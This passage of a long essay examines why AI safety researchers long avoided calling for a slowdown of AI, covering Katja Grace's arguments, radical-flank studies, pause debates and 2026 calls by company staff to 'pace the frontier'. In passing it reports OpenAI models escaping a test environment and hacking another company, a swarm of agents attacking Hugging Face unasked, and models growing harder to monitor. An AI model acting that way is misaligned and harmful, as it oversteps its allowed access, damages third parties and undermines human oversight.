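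Grace added that a lot of coordination happens without treaties. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more beautiful than modern ones. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, though nobody made them all promise to hold back. She guessed that convincing the ten most important AI lab leaders might be enough for a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this.

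Her readers disagreed about how governments would behave. One pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The risk is easy to explain, few powerful people defend the research, and covid had just shown how much harm a pandemic can do, yet governments were still funding it. If they couldn't stop that, they seemed unlikely to stop something as profitable as AI. Another replied that the United States had recently restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China at considerable cost, so it evidently took AI more seriously than virology. But it had done so to stay ahead of a rival, and a government with that motive may be willing to slow other countries' AI but not its own.

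Grace also thought that economic pressure was weaker than people assumed. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing some 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills half a million people a year worldwide, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Someone objected to another of her examples, nuclear energy, arguing that societies had held back power stations while building thousands of warheads. Similar restraint could leave the world with military AI and few of the benefits.

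In a later exchange on the same subject, a critic argued that AI combined three obstacles that had never occurred together before: scientists disagreed about the danger, stopping would be very expensive, and the whole world would have to act quickly. The reply was that the second and third obstacles had precedents, and that citing the first amounted to saying that the case for caution could never persuade everyone because it had not done so yet.

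The best defence of the double standard is that a failed campaign could do more harm than failed research. Alignment research that fails wastes some salaries and a few careers, while a failed campaign might turn AI researchers against everyone who works on safety, or tie the subject to one political party. It is therefore reasonable to want more confidence before starting a campaign. However, this is a reason to think carefully about campaigning, and hardly any of the people who used the argument went on to do so. Alignment work also had side effects, since talk of safe superintelligence had helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

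On balance, Grace's charge is justified against people who immediately answered "of course not", but not against anyone who merely ranked coordination below alignment as a use of their own time. It is weaker as evidence of a taboo, because people who are good at mathematics tend to be drawn to hard mathematical problems and to see hard political ones as hopeless. They could underestimate a kind of work they have never tried without fearing their colleagues' disapproval.

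### Whether delay would make AI safer

Another objection was that even an achievable slowdown would be pointless if everyone died a few years later anyway. Grace replied that a single year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, so people need to use only a tiny part of it well. Public opinion and relations between countries can also change quickly. If, for illustration, each extra year had a 2 per cent chance of producing a solution to alignment, five years would give a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. Anyone who thought Ord's 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was worth devoting a career to would have had trouble dismissing a chance of about the same size.

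The objection that AI would reduce other dangers had been examined more carefully. Grace quoted a 2015 text by Nick Beckstead, who worked for Open Philanthropy and had tried to estimate the effect from survey results. He found that bringing advanced AI forward "could easily result in reduced net exposure" to the most extreme catastrophes, because the world would spend less time at risk from everything else. If the other dangers that AI would remove carry a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction each year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.05 percentage points, for instance from 10 per cent to 9.9. A reduction that small seems easy to achieve, but Beckstead had at least asked the right question and looked for numbers. His text is further evidence that somebody close to the movement's largest funder had considered the speed of AI in 2015 and, on a simple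 reading, had concluded against slowing it.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave the best short case against slowing AI in comments on a draft of Grace's essay. Leaving feasibility aside, he thought delay would let unused computing power and better algorithms pile up, so a misaligned AI that arrived afterward could take over more easily. If governments banned larger training runs for six years while the price of computing halved every two years, developers could buy eight times as much computing with the same budget on the day the ban ended. They may then make a leap in a few months that would have taken six years without the ban, when everyone would have had time to study the systems in between.

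His objection is strong against a pause that lets chip production continue, but much weaker against limits on the chips themselves, which Gwern had studied and Grace included in her list of methods. Bostrom had drawn the same distinction in 2014, when he favoured slower progress in hardware. Progress in algorithms is harder to limit. One reader guessed, without much confidence, that banning training runs above $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would turn from building larger models to finding more efficient methods.

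Shah's other objection was that a slowdown would fall most heavily on careful developers. He imagined that if the public demanded limits on computing power for AGI companies, the limits might bind companies that had safety teams and talked openly about AGI, but miss those that scoffed at the idea and claimed to be building powerful tools. This objection is stronger than Alexander's point about shaming because it also applies to laws. A law that covered every training run above a certain size, whatever the company called its product, would avoid the problem within one country, though not abroad. Shah also said, speaking only for himself, that he had limited time and preferred to spend it on alignment.

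He worked for one of the companies that a slowdown would have affected, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he noted that he had written these objections after reading only the draft's introduction, so he had probably thought of them before. Together with the 2016 forum reply, which made a similar point about computing power, his comments suggest that some alignment researchers had considered whether delay was desirable, not just whether it was possible.

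Grace was less confident here than elsewhere. She found it plausible that faster progress might be smoother, or that any slowing was best saved for the end, but she thought these arguments could also be wrong, and eight years after Bostrom's chapter she knew of no decisive analysis. Being unsure about delay in 2022 was a fair reason not to campaign for it, but there was no solid basis for being sure that speed was safer.

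Grace was bolder about regulation and, like Alexander, thought that even uninformed rules would probably slow AI. Her critics answered that such rules would slow safety research too. If they halved the speed of both, researchers would have done the same amount of safety work by the time AGI arrived as they would have without the rules. The only benefit would come from other things that could happen in the extra years, such as a treaty or a change of government. A slowdown therefore helps alignment research only if it slows that research less than it slows AI, and regulators would need some of the understanding that Grace thought unnecessary to tell the two apart.

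### The goodwill of AI researchers

The fear of making enemies appears in nearly every account of the silence. Grace quoted a typical version from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher. He expected an attempt to slow AI by regulation to fail because everyone likes scientific progress, and he thought it would also make AI researchers see safety researchers as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

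Grace objected to describing calls for a slowdown as betraying, or "defecting" against, AI researchers. Those researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many of them thought their field might, so pushing for caution served their interests too. She also argued that nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else, so asking AI researchers to slow down breaks no agreement with them. In her view, safety researchers who feared retaliation should say "we might get punished" instead of talking about disloyalty.

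This argument is persuasive about ethics but doesn't address the practical worry, because losing a colleague's cooperation does the same damage whatever one calls it. The wording still matters for explaining why researchers stayed silent. Someone who thinks a campaign is risky will want to know how large the risk is. Thinking of it as a betrayal of friends may make that question seem irrelevant, so people who used the moral language may have stopped examining the idea sooner than people who had the same fears but described them plainly.

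Grace also asked who "we" were supposed to be. Even if the safety community had to stay friendly with AI companies, somebody outside it could have campaigned, since eight billion people had a stake in the result. Keeping access is a good reason for a researcher at DeepMind to be discreet, but it doesn't apply to a retired diplomat, whom a funder could have paid to campaign. The natural reply is that outsiders would have damaged the insiders anyway, because a loud demand to stop AI makes everybody who worries about AI look extreme. Unlike most of the other reasons, this one resembles a claim that social scientists have tested.

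### Whether radicals discredit moderates

A radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates, who may suffer by association or look reasonable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied this effect in the American civil rights movement, using money as his measure, in a 1984 article and then in the book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954–1970*. According to Morgan (1990), who reviewed the book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Haines traced the income that organisations received from outside supporters, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. According to a summary by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, he found that white donations flowed into moderate Black organisations as others became more radical, with no sign of the expected white backlash.

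Donations are a better measure than opinions because they cost the donor money. But Haines could not observe how much donors would have given without the radicals. Donors may have given more because the whole movement was succeeding. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) points out that radicals may also turn to drastic methods because moderates are attracting most of the attention. The paper reports two experiments designed to separate cause from effect.

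The first experiment had 1,116 American participants and concerned the animal rights movement. The second had 1,656 and concerned the climate movement. Participants read about two invented groups. The researchers varied the first group's aims and methods separately. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged property and threw stones at oil company employees' cars. The second group was moderate, and its description never changed.

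When one group used radical methods, people supported the moderate group slightly more. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the second. Each difference is about 0.14 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The groups that used radical methods became less popular.

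The results on aims matter more for AI, because a call to slow AI down is a radical demand that people can make by ordinary means. In both experiments, Simpson and colleagues found that giving the first group radical aims made no significant difference to support for the moderates. When the first group used peaceful methods, support for the moderates in the animal rights experiment was 4.90 if that group's aims were mild and 5.12 if they were radical. The corresponding figures in the climate experiment were 68.4 and 70.2. Radical aims did reduce support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals, a larger drop than violent and disruptive methods caused.

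These experiments may have exaggerated the benefit to moderates, because participants read about one group straight after the other, which makes a contrast easy to see. The researchers also noted that nobody in the experiments tried to blur the difference, whereas real opponents often insist that moderates and radicals are the same people.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). In November 2022 the protest group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample just before the protests and again afterwards, and 1,415 people answered both times. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, reported that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from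 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The more people's awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown, the more their sympathy for Friends of the Earth tended to grow.

That link is modest. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for a rise in average support of about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point increase the survey recorded. There was no comparison group that had missed the protests, and the United Nations climate conference COP27 was taking place at the same time. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies, and people who already had little sympathy for climate groups seemed, if anything, to become less sympathetic. Brent Simpson worked on both this study and the earlier experiments, so they are not entirely independent.

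Other studies have found less benefit from extreme protest. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which 8,001 people in France, nearly three times as many as in both American experiments together, read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the protesters, for climate policies such as a carbon tax and for joining the movement, and they did not increase support for a moderate group. But the two smaller studies described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found that extreme protest reduced support for the activists but not for the wider movement.

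Political loyalties may explain some of the disagreement. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. In the short term, when coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, readers of left-leaning outlets became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future, and readers of right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Neither pattern held over longer periods.

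Together, the studies suggest that radicals usually do little to harm or help moderates in the eyes of the public, and that disruptive methods carry more risk than ambitious demands. They count against the confident claim that any call for slower AI would have discredited safety research with ordinary people. But the people who kept quiet were mostly worried about how a few thousand AI researchers would react, because they needed those researchers' cooperation and the demand would have been aimed at them. The nearest equivalent in the climate experiment would be the employees whose cars the activists stoned, and no one surveyed such people about their views of moderate environmentalists.

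The comparison also requires two groups that outsiders can tell apart. Social Change Lab thought the benefit might be limited to large movements with clearly separate factions. The AI safety community in 2016 was small, and its members shared funders, conferences and often houses. An AI researcher who heard one of them call for a halt might reasonably have assumed that the rest agreed. In that case, no moderates would have benefited from the contrast, and the whole community would have been in the position of the animal rights group whose support fell by nearly two points.

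The fear of alienating AI researchers may have been correct, and it was among the easiest of the stated reasons to test. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and again in 2022, and Grace mentions writing to about a thousand in Asia alone and hearing back from perhaps a hundred. AI Impacts could have added one question about how respondents would regard safety researchers who publicly asked for slower progress, but no known survey from those years included such a question.

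## What happened once people began to speak

In April 2022, members of the AI safety community began to call openly for slowing AI, and they could see how others reacted. If a taboo had kept people quiet until then, it should have weakened quickly, without new arguments, whereas a considered judgment should have changed only when the reasons for it did, and some people should have kept objecting.

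### The months before ChatGPT

The best period for this test is the one before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the general public began discussing AI. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post appeared on LessWrong on 2 April, still April Fools' Day in California, and drew 545 comments. lc's post followed on 5 April, and on the same day another user argued for doing something else if alignment was doomed. Two more posts appeared on 8 April. One was about winning over every AI capabilities researcher, and the other, which its writer later retracted, urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound an alarm about how soon AGI might arrive.

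Five posts in a week is roughly what Granovetter's model would predict once a prominent person speaks first. Yudkowsky had told readers that the usual alternative to slowing AI would probably fail, though he had not proposed slowing it. But the same week brought new evidence. On 4 April LessWrong users were discussing a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and by 7 April they were trying out OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. Yudkowsky's candour, the new models or both could have moved someone to speak up.

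lc's post later stood at 678 points, more than any other LessWrong post from that month and nearly twice Yudkowsky's 344. It is tempting to read this as hidden support coming into the open, but points are weak evidence of agreement. LessWrong gives extra weight to the votes of established users, so 678 points may represent far fewer people. Readers also vote for posts they simply find interesting, and an essay about the cost of college outscored Yudkowsky's announcement. The total includes votes from people who arrived long afterwards, when slowing AI had become an ordinary subject. The week was odd in another way too. LessWrong's administrators had announced on 1 April that tokens worth a dollar each would replace points, and they extended the experiment the next day.

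The longer essays came more slowly. Alexander and Maas published theirs in August, and Grace published hers on 22 December. None of their arguments depended on a new AI system. This suggests that they were examining a question people had neglected, whether out of fear or because of an inherited premise, rather than one people had already studied and set aside until new facts emerged. But these were only three writers, and many of their readers still thought that trying to slow AI was a mistake.

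### A letter and an article

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause, which thousands of scientists, businesspeople and public figures signed. A week later *Time* published an article in which Yudkowsky said he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce it.

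Eighteen months earlier, Yudkowsky had said in an online chat that frightening the public would gain little time and lose a great deal of goodwill. He was already very pessimistic about alignment then, so growing pessimism explains little of the change. An indefinite halt does go further towards answering his old question of what a delay would be for. But the most obvious difference was in the audience, since ChatGPT had made AI a public subject and thousands of people had just signed a letter. This looks more like new permission to speak than new evidence about AI, although learning that a campaign has become more likely to succeed is also relevant.

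In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not ask for a slowdown. By that summer, then, people could talk publicly about extinction from AI and still be respected, so any remaining resistance to slowing AI had to come from something other than a taboo on that subject.

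### The pause debate of September 2023

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, but nobody would argue for the letter's six-month pause. Most thought that companies would need at least that long to prepare their next large models anyway. A pause would also invite the sudden leap afterwards that Shah had warned of, and countries that had not paused would catch up. People had signed the letter to show support for one of several other positions, so the signatures, like the votes on lc's post, are a poor guide to what they wanted.

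Some participants preferred to save a pause until just before dangerous AI arrived, when alignment researchers would have more advanced systems to study. If the West were two years ahead of China at that point, it could pause for slightly less than two years. David Manheim wanted governments to monitor computing power and set up regulation, then negotiate an international moratorium on systems that nobody had shown to be safe. Others wanted AI development to stop altogether.

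Nora Belrose opposed all of these. She thought an international pause would probably fail and a partial one would do harm. She expected the least cautious researchers to go to work for laboratories based in countries without restrictions, perhaps remotely, and governments there to use the opportunity to get ahead. In countries that had paused, illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, and companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a restricted model. The pause would get harder to enforce as chips became cheaper.

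She also thought a pause would stall alignment research. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and she argued that their theories from those years had mostly misled people. She saw real progress in the newer techniques for making language models helpful and harmless. A critic replied that these techniques might only teach a model to play a nicer character, in which case the failure of the old research was no evidence in favour of the new.

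Her most unusual objection was that a successful pause could lead to tyranny. She thought that enforcing a pause worldwide would very likely require a global government, and put the chance of tyranny if the pause succeeded at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 to 2 per cent, so even a pause that removed this risk entirely would lower it by at most two percentage points while raising the risk of tyranny by at least 30. Even on Ord's estimate of 10 per cent, a pause would add more risk than it removed, if the two outcomes were considered equally bad. Her objection therefore depended more on whether a pause needed a world government than on how dangerous AI was.

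Manheim accused Belrose of attacking a straw man. He was proposing something like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reduced the danger without creating a global dictatorship, rather than asking a few countries to stop at once and hope for the best. Belrose answered that she had read his proposal and did not believe the international agreement would follow. Another commenter offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful technology, either profitable or militarily useful, that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested ozone-depleting chemicals and human cloning, but granted that neither was quite what the commenter meant.

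At least one supporter of a moratorium shifted their views in response to the arguments, coming to think that a full moratorium would be harder to get than the history of nuclear weapons had suggested, but that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade. The same person concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values.

This fits the considered-judgment interpretation. The subject was no longer taboo, yet informed people still opposed a pause under their own names, gave specific reasons, and sometimes changed their minds. However, the debate does not show how common each view was, because the participants had volunteered or been willing to argue. Belrose is also a poor stand-in for the researchers whose silence needs explaining, because someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 1 or 2 per cent has much less reason to want a slowdown than someone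 who expects AI to kill everyone.

### Favouring a slowdown but not PauseAI

People closer to those researchers gave their reasons when campaigners asked why they did not support PauseAI. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that most of the community would press a magic button to slow dangerous AI, but said no such button existed. The commenter argued that a slowdown that covered only some countries, ended too early or fell mainly on the leading companies would probably do more harm than good, because it would bring more developers into contention and favour the less careful ones. The commenter held this view despite giving even odds of human-level AI within nine years.

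The campaigner replied that this amounted to demanding a perfect strategy or none. The commenter was more interested in worldwide monitoring of computing power, tests for dangerous abilities and perhaps a limit on the size of training runs. They doubted that early victories for a pause would lead to these measures. Some of the measures already count as slowing AI by Grace's definition, so the disagreement was partly about what to campaign for first.

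Another person was glad that PauseAI existed but thought that endorsing it used up political capital. Opponents could quote the endorsement against any milder proposal and claim that the proposal's supporters wanted to give away America's lead or bomb data centres. This person recalled "tons of lying" in the fight over SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the largest AI models, which the bill's supporters lost. They thought that asking only for reporting and transparency was harder to attack. The experiments on radical flanks had not tested what happens when opponents use such endorsements against moderate proposals.

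The same commenter was unsure the approach was right and admitted that it meant keeping "real" and "public" positions apart. This was self-censorship, but the commenter could explain it and openly stated its drawbacks. Someone replied that if nearly everyone in the field took the same modest position in public, the field had failed to widen the range of policies politicians would consider, leaving no alternative if that position proved inadequate.

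In 2025 an effective altruist who wanted a slowdown still reported hearing "surprisingly little open discussion" of it, and thought the movement implicitly treated those who spoke up as fringe or radical. Another member, however, had complained that support for slowing AI was becoming sacred. Both could have been right about the people they knew. Whatever had discouraged people from speaking did not disappear everywhere after lc, Grace and Yudkowsky spoke.

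### Taking the argument to the public

In 2018, MIRI announced that it would leave outreach to others. By 2026 its president, Nate Soares, had co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and toured to promote it, and the two men had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. In March 2026 Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest against the race to build AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes this as a reluctant change after decades of treating public persuasion as a distraction. On that account, they had learned a political lesson, that they could not succeed alone, rather than anything new about AI.

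Transformer attributes the earlier reluctance to speak to the worry that publicity could start a race, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did partly motivate the founding of OpenAI. But that worry is a poor reason for staying quiet after 2022, when the race had plainly begun.

Calls to slow AI became more demanding as their audience grew. In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the work had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Because the ban would end only when those conditions were met, it is much closer to Grace's third kind of slowing than to the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

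Some of the quieter researchers' fears then came true. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Public campaigning had also led to an awkward case at the Center for AI Safety, which parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks. Recordings had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman, a former television producer who took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, said he regretted the wording.

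Neither episode shows that campaigning discredited safety research as a whole. The San Francisco protest drew at most a couple of hundred people, so the more immediate problem may have been that few outsiders noticed it. Some people who worried about AI also still opposed building a popular movement. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else. He thought the field's best assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both.

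### Insiders begin to call for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, made a detailed case for restraint in 2026, speaking only for himself. He wrote that some opponents of slowing AI admit there are realistic situations in which humanity would survive only by slowing down, and he argued that their plan in those situations is in effect to die. He wanted the world at least to develop the ability to slow AI if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

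Carlsmith also revisited the race argument with an example. Suppose that if our country rushes to build superintelligence alone, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If a rival gets there first it is 60 per cent, and if neither rushes it is 10 per cent. Let a future that our country dominates be worth 1, one that the rival dominates be worth w, and extinction be worth 0. Carlsmith placed the value of the future in which neither rushes somewhere between the first two. Taking the midpoint, holding back while the rival also holds back is worth

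0.9 × (1 + w) / 2,

compared with 0.5 for rushing. Holding back is better whenever w is greater than 1/9, or about 0.11. Our country should therefore hold back, provided the rival does too, unless it thinks a future under the rival would be less than about a ninth as good as one under itself. If the rival is going to rush, however, our country does better by rushing and winning. As in Grace's game, each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.

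He acknowledged that the point was not new and cited Grace. He also remained pessimistic about international agreements, which he thought might concentrate power dangerously or give up ground to authoritarian governments, and he rejected calls to abandon technical safety research. His essay relies more on an argument people could have made years earlier than on new evidence, but it does not show the eagerness to dismiss the subject that Grace had complained about.

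The biggest change came in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who led safety work at Google. The number of signatories later reached 1,224.

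The AI company employees who called for a slowdown said that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. That incident was at most part of the cause, since Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

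Some signatories added comments that help explain why they spoke. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI could do. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed because the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. A group in a state of pluralistic ignorance lacks such knowledge. Both new evidence and new permission to speak appear in a short comment by Stephanie Chan, another Google researcher, who mentioned her repeated surprise at AI's progress and the fact that prominent leaders had already supported an ability to slow down.

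The letter is also late evidence against the fear that any call for restraint would turn AI researchers against the safety community. More than a thousand people at the companies signed it, and according to Gold, OpenAI agreed that pacing might be necessary and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. But the signers had seen AI systems write software and attack real companies. Researchers who knew only the systems of 2016 might have reacted very differently.

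The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi thought two of the letter's cleverest choices were to separate preparation from action and to use "pacing" instead of older words such as "pause" and "slowdown". People could sign without deciding whether it was time to slow down or how likely extinction was. He still took the number of signatures as a sign of more support than he had expected. The choice of words recalls Grace's remark about people wincing at "slow down AI", but it may also reflect the difference between having tools to slow down later and slowing down now.

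### Evidence and interest in the companies' change of position

In a January 2026 essay, which Zvi quoted in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticised people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". By September he wanted the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for slowing research days earlier, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*.

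In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

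Amodei also explained why he had thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he did not see what researchers would have done with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn plenty from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Others had made much the same argument in the debate of September 2023, when they proposed saving a pause until researchers had better systems to study. This makes it less likely that Amodei invented his reason afterwards as an excuse, though it doesn't prove that he held it in 2023.

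Amodei's commercial interests also make his position harder to interpret. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei presented coordination as a way for developers to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. A company in the lead can support an agreed speed limit more comfortably than one that is behind. Still, Altman, whose company was behind on Karpf's account, agreed with Amodei and told people that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That timing also suggests that the events of the summer contributed to the support for pacing.

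Both men went further on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation including limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic would also delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Although Amodei now favoured slowing AI, he still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thought people could build it safely.

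In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him because he loved technological acceleration, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's new evidence was that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that the proposal did not specify who would check that companies obeyed the limits, or what would happen if a company broke them.

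Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had accused in 2023 of "the loudest silence", was also speaking out by then. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, he went on a podcast in November to warn that AI able to do all remote work, or to outperform human AI researchers, might arrive within a year.

Only a few people left a clear record of their views both before and after they changed position.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position | What had changed |
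|---|---|---|---|
| One of lc's readers | Argued against calling for bans | Backed an organised campaign, April 2022 | Expected AGI about a decade sooner |
| Yudkowsky | Thought public fear would buy little time, 2021 | Called for a worldwide halt, March 2023 | Mainly the size of the audience |
| Amodei | Thought calls for extreme action lacked evidence, January 2026 | Wanted slower progress, September 2026 | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack |
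| Altman | Loved technological acceleration | Wanted limits on superintelligence, November 2026 | Models that were harder to monitor |

Three of the four pointed to something new about AI or how soon it would arrive, as people should when they revise a considered judgment. But two of those three run AI companies, and had reasons to oppose a slowdown that a researcher at Oxford or MIRI did not share. Grace and Maas wrote without waiting for new evidence, but they had never published a case against slowing AI. Neither had most of the researchers who said nothing before 2022, so their later support can't be checked against an earlier argument.

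## How other movements handled their own radical demands

Few members of the AI safety community wrote down why they kept quiet about slowing AI, but people in some older movements left better records. British abolitionists, American gay rights lawyers and climate campaigners all held back a demand or an idea that some of their members favoured. In 1974, molecular biologists did the opposite and publicly asked their own field to stop certain experiments. In each case it helps to know whether people discussed the matter among themselves and recorded a decision, how they treated dissenters, and what ended the restraint.

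### The slave trade and slavery

On 22 May 1787 twelve men in London formed a committee against the slave trade. Ten of them met on 7 June to choose a public name, and realised they first had to decide what to campaign against. They could attack the trade, which carried captives from Africa to the colonies, or slavery itself, which held those captives and their children in the West Indies, or both. Thomas Clarkson, one of the twelve, later described the discussion in detail.

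The members feared that if they asked for everything, they might get nothing. Parliament had an undisputed right to regulate commerce, but the members doubted that it could interfere in the colonies' internal affairs. Warships and customs officers could enforce a ban on the slave trade, but nobody could guarantee what happened on a plantation. If the members left slavery itself alone, opponents could not accuse them of meddling with the planters' property.

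They also predicted that planters who could no longer buy captives would have to keep alive the people they already held, and so would feed them better, work them less harshly and encourage them to marry and raise children. They thought each improvement would bring enslaved people closer to freedom. The committee expected the smaller demand to achieve much of the larger one, and chose to campaign against the trade alone.

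The committee's decision to oppose the slave trade but not slavery itself was a considered judgment. The members raised the bolder demand, compared it with the alternative and gave reasons that later events could test. But Clarkson published his account only after Parliament had abolished the trade in 1807, when the decision looked wise, and his description of the meeting mentions no objection. According to a chronology by Harmer, Granville Sharp had urged the committee to oppose slavery as well, and the other founders refused. They still elected him chairman, so his disagreement did him little harm.

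Clarkson found a different kind of silence when he went to Bristol that summer to collect evidence. People there talked openly about the slave trade, and everybody seemed to detest it, but no one thought of abolishing it. Fear of speaking doesn't explain why they didn't. Their case is close to the suggestion that slowing AI never occurred to many people.

In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, an abolitionist from Leicester, pointed out in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* that the committee's forecast had failed, since Britain still kept slaves seventeen years after banning the trade. She admitted that nearly all abolitionists wanted gradual emancipation, because they thought enslaved people were not yet ready for freedom. She answered them with research by Clarkson, one of the movement's leaders. He had studied more than 500,000 emancipated people, many of them freed suddenly, and had not found one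 case of revenge or refusal to work. Heyrick asked why, given this evidence, he had not called for immediate emancipation.

Some of her other arguments were weaker. She claimed that slavery would end if a tenth of the British population gave up West Indian sugar, but did not explain the calculation. She also inferred that slaveholders must have invented the idea of gradual emancipation, since it suited them so well. That does not follow, and the committee of 1787 had reached its own cautious position independently. Her best argument was that outrage fades, so people who postpone a demand gradually get used to the thing they meant to oppose. Someone who decided in 2015 to wait before calling for slower AI could have had the same problem.

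Abolitionists treated Heyrick's supporters worse than they had treated Sharp. According to Quakers in the World's *Elizabeth Heyrick*, the movement's leading spokesman in Parliament, William Wilberforce, told its leaders not to speak at women's meetings because the women supported Heyrick. He also disapproved of women campaigning at all, so her demand may not have been his only reason.

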